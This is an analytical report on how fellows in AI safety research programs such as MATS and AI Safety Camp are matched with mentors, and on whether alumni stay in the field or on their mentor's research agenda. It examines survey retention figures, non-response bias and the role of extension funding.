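# Whether alignment program alumni stay on their mentor's research agenda

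## How the programs pair newcomers with mentors, and what counts as staying

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large unintended harm, through technical research and work on policy and security. Newcomers can enter the field through a short research program, in which a newcomer, called a fellow, spends a few months on a project under a mentor, an experienced researcher who usually works at an AI company, a research institute or a university. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) has run such a program since late 2021 and counted 631 alumni when it opened applications for its winter 2027 cohort. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs another, and AI Safety Camp runs an online version with shorter hours.

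Mentors bring their own research agendas to these programs, but nobody seems to have published how many fellows still work on those agendas a few years later. MATS reports how many alumni work in AI safety, which is a much looser standard. A fellow who moved from studying the insides of neural networks to advising a government on AI policy would meet it. Measuring whether fellows stay on their mentor's agenda requires knowing how they come to work on it and deciding what counts as staying.

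### From application to first job

Applicants to the winter 2027 round of MATS first completed a general form, which asked for their background, short written answers and the names of two references, and included a 20-minute reasoning test. They also chose one or more of seven tracks, the program's broadest divisions. Someone hoping to study the insides of neural networks would choose the Empirical track. The second stage of that track began with standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Applicants who passed then chose their streams.

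A stream is a group led by one or a few mentors with a shared research agenda. Applicants can apply to any number of streams within the tracks still open to them, and MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. They answer each stream's questions and rank the streams by preference. The mentors then read the applications, often interview applicants or give them a work test, and submit their own rankings. MATS uses both sets of rankings to decide on offers.

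In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, an unsigned analysis of that round, covers the 108 applicants who accepted an offer. Forty of them (37%) joined the stream they had ranked first, and 66 (61%) joined one of their top three. Another 24 joined a stream further down their list, and 18 joined one that was not on it, often because they had never submitted a list. Most fellows therefore get an agenda they asked for, but a fair number don't. If a fellow in the second group changes direction after the program, they may only be going back to what they originally wanted.

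The process also favors people who are already close to the agenda. In the same round, MATS kept an empirical applicant's research-skills score at full value if their experience directly matched the streams they had applied to, but scaled it to 85% for adjacent experience and 60% for distant experience. An applicant from 2024 had a similar impression from the interviews, writing in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* that machine learning research close to the mentor's interests counted for much more than anything else on the résumé. Selection therefore explains part of any later persistence, since fellow and mentor often shared an interest before they met.

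The main MATS program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, full time, mostly in Berkeley or London. The fellow meets the mentor for at least an hour a week and also works with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps with planning and stalled projects. MATS asks for a project proposal or research plan during the program and a poster at the end. How much of the project is the fellow's own idea depends on the stream. In the autumn 2026 cohort, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assigned the direction and let the fellow decide how to pursue it. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, mentor and fellow chose a project together within the center's goals. One biosecurity mentor was open to ideas well outside the suggested list. A fellow who completes an assigned ten-week project has tried the mentor's agenda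 but has not necessarily adopted it.

Some mentors run a longer selection process of their own. Neel Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internals to work out how it produces its outputs. Nanda described his process for the early 2026 cohort in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*. Applicants spent about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and wrote up what they had learned. About 32 of them would enter a five-week online exploration phase, and about eight of those would continue to the 12-week research phase. In an earlier cohort, five people who did not advance past the exploration phase found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part in it. Anyone sorting alumni by mentor has to decide whether to count those five under Nanda's agenda or their later mentors'.

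After the main program, about three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Fellows may then take a job at an AI company, a nonprofit, a university or a government institute, help found an organization and work there, or leave for a job outside the field.

### Where the other two programs differ

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. All the mentors come from one company, and the research questions follow its priorities. According to Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor. Fellows therefore join the program before they choose an agenda, whereas in most MATS streams they have applied to a particular mentor. But MATS also has an Anthropic stream that works in much the same way as the Fellows Program. Researchers pitch projects at the start,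 fellows have about a week to try some of them, and assignments follow in the second week. For fellows who settle on a project after arriving, it makes sense to measure persistence from that project, which their application may not mention.

AI Safety Camp is further from the apprenticeship model. Its most recent round ran online from January to April 2026. Project leads propose the work, which the organizers approve before the teams start, and pick their own teams. The camp asks leads to put in at least 10 hours a week. One year of a PhD or having finished MATS is enough to qualify as a research lead. The lead is thus often closer to a peer than a mentor, and may not have a settled agenda for anyone to stay on. One project listed for 2026 was on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of trouble, and the conditions under which they fail. A team member who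 still works on probes two years later has stayed with the topic, but it is harder to say whether they have stayed with a mentor's agenda.

### Five things "staying" can mean

In this report, an area is a broad kind of work within AI safety, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) or evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do). An agenda is a specific line of research within an area, with its own problem, methods and reasons for expecting the work to help. MATS tracks are a separate grouping from both. MATS defines the Empirical track by its methods, and the track includes interpretability, AI control, red-teaming and several other areas.

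*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists more than a dozen research agendas under interpretability alone. One is to reverse-engineer networks completely, another is to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, and a third is to track how structure forms during training. Two MATS streams in the same area can therefore have quite different aims. Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq want projects that improve methods for reverse-engineering networks, according to MATS's page *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*. Their main tool is parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts. Nanda's stream starts from a safety problem and uses whatever method helps, which may mean just reading the model's written reasoning.

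Suppose a fellow spends the program on parameter decomposition in the Sharkey and Bushnaq stream. Three years on, there are at least five ways to say that this person stayed:

- They are still in AI safety. A job in AI policy is enough. The share of alumni who pass this test is field retention.
- They are still in research. They might now run experiments on AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work out of models that nobody can fully trust.
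- They are still in the same area. They might build lie detectors from a model's internal activity, which is interpretability but has little to do with decomposing weights.
- They are still on the same agenda, and work on parameter decomposition, perhaps at a university with no tie to either mentor. The share who pass this test is agenda persistence.
- They still work with the mentor, say as a colleague at Goodfire, the company where Sharkey is a principal investigator.

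Most of these definitions of staying are stricter than the one before, but a former fellow can meet either of the last two without meeting the other, because mentors change agendas too. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. By the time of the call for the early 2026 cohort, Nanda was "fairly pessimistic" about complete reverse-engineering. Late in 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, announced that the team had given up that goal in favor of work it could check against concrete tasks. The team concluded that the new approach was no longer mechanistic interpretability. A former fellow who followed Nanda through this change left the original agenda, and one who carried on with reverse-engineering stayed on it without the mentor.

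Smaller shifts are common. What appears to be an earlier description of Sharkey's stream, MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, calls for projects informed by one particular version of parameter decomposition, while the later description names a newer version and adds other ideas. Most people would call that one agenda, but the available maps of the field leave room for disagreement. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* groups work into agendas by similar methods, similar aims "or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Under the sociological criterion, following a leader to a new topic could count as staying on the agenda by definition. The editors also split and merged many of their roughly 70 agendas in 2025, and they describe the resulting scheme as specific to that year.

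Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) puts the agenda at 30 to 60 full-time workers and names both Nanda and Sharkey among them, although Sharkey's own stream is for reverse-engineering work. A researcher who used that list to classify alumni might record a move from Sharkey's stream to Nanda's team as staying, but the same move would count as a switch under the stream descriptions.

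### One invented cohort, many rates

The share of alumni who stay depends heavily on the definition of staying. Suppose that of 100 alumni, 78 work in AI safety. Of these, 55 do research, including 35 in the area of their program project. Of those 35, 20 are on the same agenda, and 10 of those 20 still work with their mentor. For simplicity, each group here is a subset of the previous one, but real careers may not fit this pattern.

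| What counts as staying | Alumni | Share of all 100 | Share of the 55 in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in AI safety | 78 | 78% | – |
| Still in research | 55 | 55% | 100% |
| Same area | 35 | 35% | 64% |
| Same agenda | 20 | 20% | 36% |
| Still with the mentor | 10 | 10% | 18% |

Depending on the definition of staying, 78% of this cohort stayed, or 10% did. If staying means working on the same agenda, the rate is 20% of all alumni or 36% of those still in research. A funder who wants to know how many researchers an agenda gains for every 100 people trained needs the first rate. The second is better for measuring whether people who remain researchers tend to keep their topic, but it can rise even if nobody returns to the mentor's agenda. For example, if 15 of the researchers who had already changed agendas left research, it would rise from 36% to 50% (20 of 40).

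Real figures have the same problem, and some cover only the people who answered a survey. AI Safety Camp's organizers commissioned an evaluation from Arb Research, which found that 17 of 24 survey respondents (71%) worked in AI safety or had a side project in it. The respondents were about a tenth of all participants. Arb also looked up 101 people from three of the camps and found that 67 had written something related to AI or AI safety and 48 had a publication. Each figure counts a different thing, so none can be used as an estimate of another.

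Most mentors also have too few fellows for a meaningful rate of staying on their particular agenda. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, little more than one fellow per mentor. Nanda, who has had about 60 fellows over the years, is one of the few mentors for whom a separate rate would be informative.

The date of measurement matters just as much. MATS put field retention at 80% for alumni who graduated before 2025 and later at 75% for those who graduated before 2026. The drop could mean that people left, that the newest graduates had not yet found jobs, or that the later cohorts differed from the earlier ones. A single snapshot of all alumni can't distinguish these explanations, because it mixes people a few months out of the program with people four years out. *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (2024), which covers scientists in 38 OECD countries, avoids this problem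 by following people who started at the same time, and counts them as having left science when they stop publishing in academic journals.

Publications are also slow to show who has left. *Mapping the gender attrition gap in academic psychology* (2025) counts a researcher as gone only after five years without a paper, and treats anyone who published too recently for that test as undecided. Under such a rule, hardly any MATS alumni could yet count as having left, since the program is only about five years old. A shorter window can mistake old work for staying, because papers often appear months after the work is done and a publication in the first year may just be the program project. For this reason, Arb Research excluded the camp project and any follow-on work from one of its counts.

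The earliest dates are nearly useless for measuring whether fellows stay on their mentor's agenda. Nearly everyone is on it on the last day of the program, and many fellows are still finishing the same project during an extension. Two years after the main program looks more informative, because by then even a 12-month extension is over and the fellow has had time to choose what to work on next.

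## What alumni surveys and career tracking record

No program seems to have published where its fellows were two years after they finished. The available figures combine several cohorts on a single date, and most concern field retention, the loosest meaning of staying. They come from two surveys of MATS alumni, a percentage that MATS quotes when recruiting, and two attempts by people outside the programs to trace careers from public records. At face value, they suggest that about three quarters of alumni or more remain in AI safety, but the reliability of that estimate depends on what happened to the alumni nobody heard from. None of these sources counts how many fellows stayed on their mentor's agenda, though a few contain hints.

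### How many alumni still work in AI safety

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, which means making models more powerful.

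MATS adds the first two groups together and reports that 78% were doing alignment work. Among the five meanings of staying, this is closest to "still in research". It is probably a stricter test than field retention, since a former fellow who had gone into AI policy might not fit either group. But it doesn't measure whether alumni stayed in the same area or on the same agenda, because a respondent who had moved from interpretability to the theory of agents would have given the same answer as one who hadn't moved.

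Respondents chose their own category, and the capabilities figure shows how unclear the categories are. MATS first reported 7% and later corrected it to 1.4%. The original count of five included two people who had not finished the program in the period the survey covered, and two others whose answers arrived in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Of the three from the early cohorts, two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and one of them described the job as both alignment and pretraining. The third worked at a startup incubator on companies meant to boost AI safety, which many people would count as staying in the field.

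The two MATS figures for field retention proper, 80% and later 75%, come from its recruitment material. MATS gave the first in its 2025 call for applications, and MATS still used it when it recruited for summer 2026. The second is now on the MATS website. Because it also covers the people who graduated in 2025, quite different histories could lie behind the drop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people graduated before 2025 and 200 during 2025:

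| What happened | In the field, of the 300 early alumni | In the field, of the 200 from 2025 | In the field, of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early alumni left, but fewer new graduates found work in the field | 240 (80%) | 135 (68%) | 375 (75%) |
| Some early alumni left, and new graduates did as well as the early ones had | 215 (72%) | 160 (80%) | 375 (75%) |

In the first case, nobody established in the field has left it. In the second, about one in ten of the early alumni who were in the field a year ago have left. A mixture of the two is more likely than either alone. The result also depends on whether MATS counts the extension as working in the field, since some 2025 graduates may have been in theirs at the time of the count. MATS would have to report the 2025 graduates separately, or follow the pre-2025 group for another year, to distinguish the two cases.

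The wording also changed between the two figures, from "AI safety/security" to "AI alignment, transparency, and security". For both figures, MATS gave neither the number of people behind the percentage nor a rule for deciding who counts. A five-point difference could come partly from a change in how MATS classified borderline jobs.

In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay found a similar number across a wider set of programs. Clay reviewed 647 profiles of current participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, an AI governance fellowship. The rest came from smaller programs in research, policy and journalism. In the preliminary results, around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

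Clay produced that figure quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and a subjective judgment about whether each person worked in AI safety, and asked readers to treat it as a rough indication. A stricter definition of AI safety could have given a figure well below 80% from the same profiles. A third of the profiles also came from MATS, so the figure provides less independent support for MATS's own figure than it might seem to.

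### Who is missing from the figures

People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the 78% published from the 2024 survey may be too high. Of the 72 people who responded, 56 reported doing alignment work. If those 72 were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni. The true rate would be 36% if everyone who didn't reply had left alignment research, and 90% if all of them were still in it. Neither extreme is plausible, but even if half of the non-respondents were doing alignment work, the rate for the whole group would be about 63%.

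MATS knew that the survey was incomplete. When a reader asked how many alumni worked at AI companies, MATS replied that it was separately researching where each person had ended up, since that information was usually public. The later headline figure of 80% may rest on this work, though MATS hasn't said so. If it does, non-response is less of a worry for that figure than for the survey.

The second MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has 123 respondents from the first eight cohorts, with the sixth, seventh and eighth most heavily represented. MATS counted more than 450 alumni around that time, so perhaps a quarter of them replied. Participation was opt-in, and in its unsigned published analysis, MATS warns that the respondents lean heavily toward engaged and successful alumni. In a companion overview, MATS (2026) recommends using the survey only as an upper bound.

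The 2025 survey can't supply a better retention rate, and its employment figures are also inconsistent. Its table covers 106 of the respondents and has one column for people at AI safety organizations and another for people at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. For the 18 respondents from the latest cohort, the figures are 94% and 100%, so either the categories overlap almost completely or there was a coding error. The accompanying text puts the share at AI safety organizations at 50 to 80% or more across cohorts, but no cohort in the table is below 83%. These columns are therefore not a reliable breakdown of where alumni work.

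Clay's dataset has a different gap, because it includes only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which Clay estimates is a third to a half of all alumni. One reader pointed out that MATS claimed 446 alumni when Clay had found 218. The reader suspected that people who had left AI safety were more likely to drop MATS from their profiles, because the name would mean little to their new employers. That would make the 80% too high. Senior people in the field might also remove MATS to reduce unsolicited messages, which would make the 80% too low. The reader thought the first effect was probably larger, which seems right, but nobody has checked.

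AI Safety Camp is the only program where a survey can be compared with an independent search for the same kind of effect. Holton and Yagudin, who assessed the camp for Arb Research, wanted to know how many participants had become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. Of the 24 survey respondents, four (17%) believed the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight described it as a nudge in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was not pivotal for anyone who didn't respond, the four represent only 1.6% of the 249 participants.

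Holton and Yagudin then researched the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Twenty-one had published something related to AI or AI safety after the camp and nothing before it, not counting the camp project and any follow-on work. Eight of those 21 (7.9% of the full group) had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field, so they had plausibly changed course after the camp. Holton and Yagudin's final estimate was 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

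The survey alone was therefore consistent with any figure from 1.6% to 17%, and the search produced a figure in between. Arb's two directors were camp alumni, although Holton investigated independently. The result is still less flattering than a figure based on the survey replies would have been.

Holton and Yagudin's 5 to 10% estimates how many researchers AI Safety Camp added, with an attempt to allow for what people would have done anyway, so comparing it with the 75 or 80% for MATS doesn't show that the camp loses nearly everyone. The eight exclude anyone who had published on AI safety before the camp, even if they continued for years afterward, but could include someone who published a single paper and then left. The assessment's closest figure to field retention is the survey's 71%, which rests on the same 24 replies.

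Most programs provide much less than this. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 programs, including MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program, AI Safety Camp, SPAR and Astra. Only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Talos, an AI governance fellowship, does give the counts behind its 70% figure (58 of 83 alumni), but Thomas-Walters found that figure only in an appeal for donations.

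### Who leaves research, and what they do instead

About a fifth of respondents to the 2024 survey, roughly 15 people, were doing neither alignment research nor capabilities work. MATS published a selection of alumni's descriptions of their jobs and plans, which give some idea of where people go but not how many go to each place.

Respondents repeatedly mentioned policy. One wanted to continue working on AI policy in the US government, and another was considering AI governance because so few people there had technical knowledge. MATS noted that many respondents were pursuing academia or considering government and policy work. A technical fellow who moves into policy may well make good use of their training, but has almost certainly left the mentor's agenda.

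Classifying alumni by employer alone can't show whether someone at a university continued their work from the program. One former fellow had a postdoc on topics unrelated to alignment and thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had gone back to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from the program into a thesis project.

Some people leave because they can't find paid work. One respondent had been applying for years to any AI safety position that fitted their constraints, had tried living on short-term grants, and now found it too stressful. MATS followed up with 18 fellows about five months after its spring 2024 extension, and found that three had no job and one was building skills in an industry outside AI safety. A persistence rate based only on current work can't distinguish fellows who changed their minds about an agenda from those who gave it up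 because nobody would pay them to work on it.

Others find that the work or the surroundings don't suit them. One respondent wrote that MATS had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement, though they added that this might be a useful realization and was not only MATS's fault. In the AI Safety Camp survey, one of the 24 respondents had left AI safety and another was still hoping to get in. The low number of reported departures probably reflects who answers surveys more than how often people leave.

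A more recent essay, *What happens after we bring people into AI safety?*, describes a participant in the Generator Residency, a summer program at a shared AI safety workplace in the San Francisco Bay Area. The participant arrived well connected and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field. They burned out quickly, moved back toward a more conventional career, and gave up some of the AI safety work they had already been doing. The essay also cites a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, in which 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. That sample was small and self-selected, and considering either step is very different from taking it. Still, the essay rightly notes that placement figures count someone who takes a job in the field as a success even if they leave six months later.

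Some alumni go on to another fellowship, which doesn't clearly count as staying or leaving. In Clay's dataset, 72 of the 647 people (11.1%) did so. The rate was 6.9% for MATS alumni and 20.2% for alumni of ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, England. Clay suggested that ERA works partly as a feeder for other programs.

A second fellowship usually brings a second mentor, so it is a natural time to change agendas. One person who replied to Clay compared doing more than one fellowship to students doing internships in different fields before they graduate. But the dataset doesn't record mentors or topics, and a fellow could just as well use a second program to continue the same work under someone else. The same person found that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. Some may have returned to the same mentor, while others may have come back because they wanted a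 different one.

### What the surveys contain about agendas

Neither MATS survey has a published result on whether alumni still work on their mentor's agenda. The closest evidence is in individual answers from 2024, which include some clear cases of continuity. One respondent, in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, was continuing research from MATS. Another had been in "continuous productive research dialogue" with their mentor for almost two years. A third was about to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic to work on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. It is impossible to classify this move without knowing who the respondent's MATS mentor was.

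Some answers also suggest movement away from a mentor's agenda. One respondent planned to finish their current project and then decide whether to stay in technical research at all. Another had about ten project ideas to pursue independently, and preferred ones that built on other people's work. MATS picked these answers as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how common each outcome was. They do establish that some alumni of the early cohorts stayed on their mentor's agenda and others moved away from it within roughly two years of the program.

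The surveys are somewhat more informative about what alumni gained from the program. In 2025, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their résumé, and 24 with giving them professional connections. Twenty-one named a reference from their mentor, and 13 named individual support from MATS staff. Skill was the most common single answer, so the unsigned analysis's conclusion that alumni credit connections and credentials more than skill is true only if the relevant answers are added together.

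Most of these benefits would be just as useful on a different agenda. Someone who has learned to run experiments on language models can run them for another team, and a stronger résumé helps with almost any employer. A mentor's reference is different, since it probably carries the most weight with people who know the mentor's work. Those 21 answers would be the first place to look for evidence that mentors keep fellows on an agenda by helping them get jobs, but the published analysis doesn't connect the answers to what the respondents worked on later.

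Fellows' peers may influence them as much as their mentors do. In the 2024 survey, 72% of respondents rated mentorship as either the best thing about the program or a large share of what they gained from it, and 82% said the same of their peers. Sixty-three percent had met a research collaborator through the program. One respondent described getting a better picture of the field by "osmosis" from seminars, peers, other mentors and people at parties, and found it hard to credit anyone in particular. Fellows spend ten weeks among people working on dozens of other agendas, so they have many chances to find one they like better.

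Other programs' publicity doesn't show whether alumni stay on their mentor's research agenda. The closest any program comes is a statement by LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London in which teams of three or four write a paper under a supervisor. It says that many alumni "have continued working with their supervisors", or are doing AI safety research in PhD programs, but gives no number. LASR Labs also says, most recently in its call for winter 2027, that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, though that figure could include people who have since left the field.

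ERA's *Alumni outcomes* goes further and states that fellows pursue research directions that "persist long beyond their time at ERA". The evidence is testimonials and a list of employers for 27 of more than 200 fellows. For the list, ERA selected people who are actively working on risks from advanced AI, so it can't show what share stayed. The list is also partly out of date, since it places Claire Dennis at the Centre for the Governance of AI while the profile just above it has Dennis at Microsoft. ERA also gives fellows considerable ownership of their research problem, so a direction that persists may have been the fellow's own from the start.

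PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields such as biology and mathematics into AI safety, describes individual fellows in its retrospective on 2024. One, a mathematics professor at the University of Toronto, worked on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, and planned to continue collaborating with researchers who apply it to interpretability. Another produced work that PIBBSS described as in line with the fellow's existing trajectory, so staying on the same topic would show little about the mentor's influence. The public version of the retrospective gives no rates, and PIBBSS keeps the full version for its funders.

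There is therefore no published figure for how many alumni stay on their mentor's agenda, at MATS or apparently at any other program of this type. The retention figures set a rough upper limit. Someone who has left AI safety has almost certainly left the mentor's agenda too, so if 75 to 80% of alumni are still in the field, the share still on their mentor's agenda can't be much higher than that. The figures set no lower limit, because they would be the same even if all of those alumni had changed agendas.

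Some of the missing information probably exists already. MATS keeps a publication tracker with 584 entries, which MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses for paper and citation counts, and someone could classify the same papers by topic. In reply to Thomas-Walters, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that the funder Coefficient Giving had made several detailed internal studies of the program's impact but never released them. He added that MATS was working on an updated analysis. To measure agenda persistence, that analysis would have to record what each fellow worked on during the program and at a fixed interval afterward.

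## What extension funding does to a fellow's direction

MATS fellows could change agendas when the main program ends, but most go into an extension. Extensions can last a year, so they accounted for about 60% of all fellow time in early 2026, according to MATS. During an extension, fellows have good reasons to keep working on the project they began with their mentor, at least until they publish it. They also have more freedom than in the main program, but MATS hasn't published figures on how they use it.

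### How fellows get an extension

In 2023 and 2024, MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade on a research plan, and whether the fellow had raised money elsewhere when deciding on extensions. The money usually came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individual researchers, or from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. MATS treated a grant as evidence of quality because someone outside the program had judged the research worth funding.

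Of the 60 fellows in the main program in summer 2023, 33 applied for the extension and MATS accepted 25. In the next round, for spring 2024, it accepted 36 of 50 applicants. MATS reports that 42 fellows from that cohort asked the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for their extension and 30 succeeded (71%), while another five already had grants they could use. Over roughly the same period, the fund overall approved only 24% of the applications that it didn't reject at first sight, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*. MATS fellows may have been stronger applicants, but the fund also valued their mentors. When its managers decided to support a master's student at Stanford, they noted as a drawback that the student might get less relevant mentorship than people on a MATS extension.

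MATS changed its extension rules in 2025. In September 2024, it offered a four-month extension and decided largely on mentor endorsement and outside funding (MATS, 2024). Six months later, it offered 6 to 12 months and replaced the outside funding criterion with a double-blind review of the research plan (MATS, 2025). The change may have been messier in practice, since an older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives dates for the winter 2026 program but still includes an instruction for fellows to find their own funding. That version also has leftover dates from summer 2025, so the instruction may be outdated too. MATS now arranges the funding itself and pays $7,680 a month during the extension, compared with $6,400 in the main program.

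Fellows who apply for an extension are about as likely to get one as they were in 2023. MATS accepted 76% of applicants in 2023 and 72% in spring 2024, and its current help page, *Frequently asked questions*, gives a rate of about 80% for recent cohorts. But the share of all fellows who continue rose from 42% of the summer 2023 cohort to approximately 75% by the time MATS recruited for summer 2026. If both current figures are right, about 94% of fellows now apply, compared with 55% in summer 2023. This estimate is rough, partly because MATS (2026) has also said that "over 80%" of all fellows receive an extension. Some of the 2023 fellows also had less need of one because their mentors hired them straight away. Even so, continuing after the main program is now the norm, and fellows no longer have to persuade an outside funder to support them.

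### Why the same project usually continues

About halfway through the main program, each fellow writes a research plan. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the instructions for the summer 2024 cohort, asked fellows to explain why they had chosen their project "in consultation with your mentor" and what they might do after MATS if it went well. MATS modeled the plan on a good application to the Long-Term Future Fund. Fellows who wanted an extension would base their grant proposals on it, so they were making the case for continuing a project only a few weeks after starting it. Small departures from the plan were fine, but a fellow whose project changed significantly during the extension might have to contact the fund.

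The same instructions describe the mentor's assessment as the primary measure for progression. According to the older help page, MATS's executives usually deferred to the mentor's judgment, and funders probably did too.

What mentors endorse is less clear. In summer 2023, MATS asked them how strongly they supported "the scholar's research continuing". In the next round, it asked whether the fellow should get further support to continue AI safety research, and a mentor could say yes even if the fellow planned to leave the mentor's agenda. The average answer was 8.1 out of 10 both times. In a later analysis of several cohorts, MATS found that mentors' ratings of separate qualities mostly reflected a single overall impression of the fellow. Mentors may therefore endorse fellows more for being good researchers than for staying on the agenda.

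Mentors have a stake in their fellows' projects. After the winter 2023–24 program, far fewer mentors than expected reported that MATS had helped advance their own agenda. MATS mainly blamed first-time mentors' high expectations of what a fellow could do in ten weeks. A mentor whose project is half finished would naturally want the fellow to stay and finish it. MATS has also observed that fellows sometimes hide problems from mentors because mentors evaluate them. A fellow would find it awkward to raise doubts about the mentor's agenda just before asking for an endorsement.

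Blind review of the plan gives someone other than the mentor a say. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* compares plan grades with mentor ratings and finds correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Reviewers are evidently judging something different from mentors. But they are still grading a plan for the mentored project, so their independence doesn't help a fellow who proposes to drop it.

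Unfinished work probably influences a fellow's direction more than any of these rules. When MATS asked fellows from the spring 2024 extension why they had applied, almost all said they were excited to continue their research. They had just built up momentum in the main program and were far from publishable results. At the end of the two preceding main programs, fellows had named their publication record more often than any other obstacle to a career in AI safety, and the quickest way to improve it is to finish the paper already under way. The deadline for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, was also May 22, less than eight weeks after the extension began, so fellows had little time to start something new.

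### More freedom and less of the mentor

Fellows see less of their mentors during the extension. Fellows from the spring 2024 round advised later fellows to prepare for "potential mentor absence" and to agree in advance on how much support to expect. Almost half of that cohort worked remotely, and most of the others were in London. Research managers took over some of the support, including help choosing and prioritizing research directions.

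The extension also has fewer events and commitments. Sara Price, one of the fellows, considered it the most valuable part of MATS because it gave people time to "explore independently and also collaborate more broadly with people in other streams". Such collaboration can introduce a fellow to another mentor's agenda while they still have funding. In summer 2023, a few fellows switched streams earlier, during the main program, to work with a mentor who suited them better.

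A fellow who continues a project may not be continuing the mentor's agenda. About a quarter of the summer 2023 fellows reported total creative control over their research direction. Another quarter picked a project from a list or were assigned one, and the rest fell somewhere in between. Some mentors encouraged fellows to change direction often so they would get better at judging which research is worth doing.

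Longer extensions should give fellows more freedom to choose their own direction. Four months is about long enough to turn a ten-week project into a paper, while a fellow with a year can finish the paper and start another project. Their choice of second project would be much better evidence of whether they stay on their mentor's agenda than finishing the first, especially if the mentor was no longer closely involved.

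### The spring 2024 extension

The best-documented extension ran from April to July 2024. It had 36 fellows, up from 26 in the previous round, and none left early. About 75% released their results in some form, such as a paper, a blog post or code. MATS's retrospective is inconsistent about how many reached a conference or a peer-reviewed paper. Its summary gives 57% of the people who released something, or about 15 fellows, but the main text gives 57% of the whole cohort, or about 21.

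Toward the end, 16 fellows, most of them based in London, answered a survey about their plans. Their median certainty was 6.5 out of 10, and at least 60% were unsure about their career direction. Some asked which research agendas were the most promising, though MATS didn't report how many. This suggests that after roughly six months on a project, at least some fellows had not settled on its agenda.

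About five months after the extension, MATS reached 18 of the 36. Eleven (61%) were working full time on AI safety and another four (22%) were doing some work related to it. Their situations were quite varied:

| Situation about five months later | Fellows | Share of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 | 33% |
| PhD | 4 | 22% |
| No work yet | 3 | 17% |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 | 6% |
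| Co-founded a safety organization | 1 | 6% |
| Job at a safety organization | 1 or 3 | 6% or 17% |

The last row is uncertain because the summary gives 6% (one person) at "technical safety orgs", while the main text gives about 17% (three people) at "established orgs", which may cover more kinds of employer. Three seems a little more likely because, if the categories don't overlap, the table then accounts for all 18 people, whereas with one it leaves out two.

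None of these categories shows which agenda a fellow is pursuing. An independent researcher can continue the mentor's line of work as long as someone funds it, while a PhD student usually needs a supervisor who is interested in it. MATS found that few fellows ended up doing exactly what they had planned. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of one who did. For many of these fellows, the topic of their next project probably depended a good deal on which offer or grant came through. Half the cohort is missing from the follow-up, so the shares in the table are also uncertain.

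### What the publication tracker can add

MATS's publication tracker covers far more people. MATS assigns each alumnus to the last cohort they took part in, and counts an extension as a cohort of its own. It is therefore possible to compare people who stopped after the main program with people who went on to an extension:

| Cohort | Published, main program last | Published, extension last |
|---|---|---|
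| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

In every cohort, extension alumni were 10 to 32 percentage points more likely to have published than other alumni, probably because they had more paid time to finish their project. Many of these publications are probably the program project itself, so they are weak evidence that fellows stayed on their mentor's agenda.

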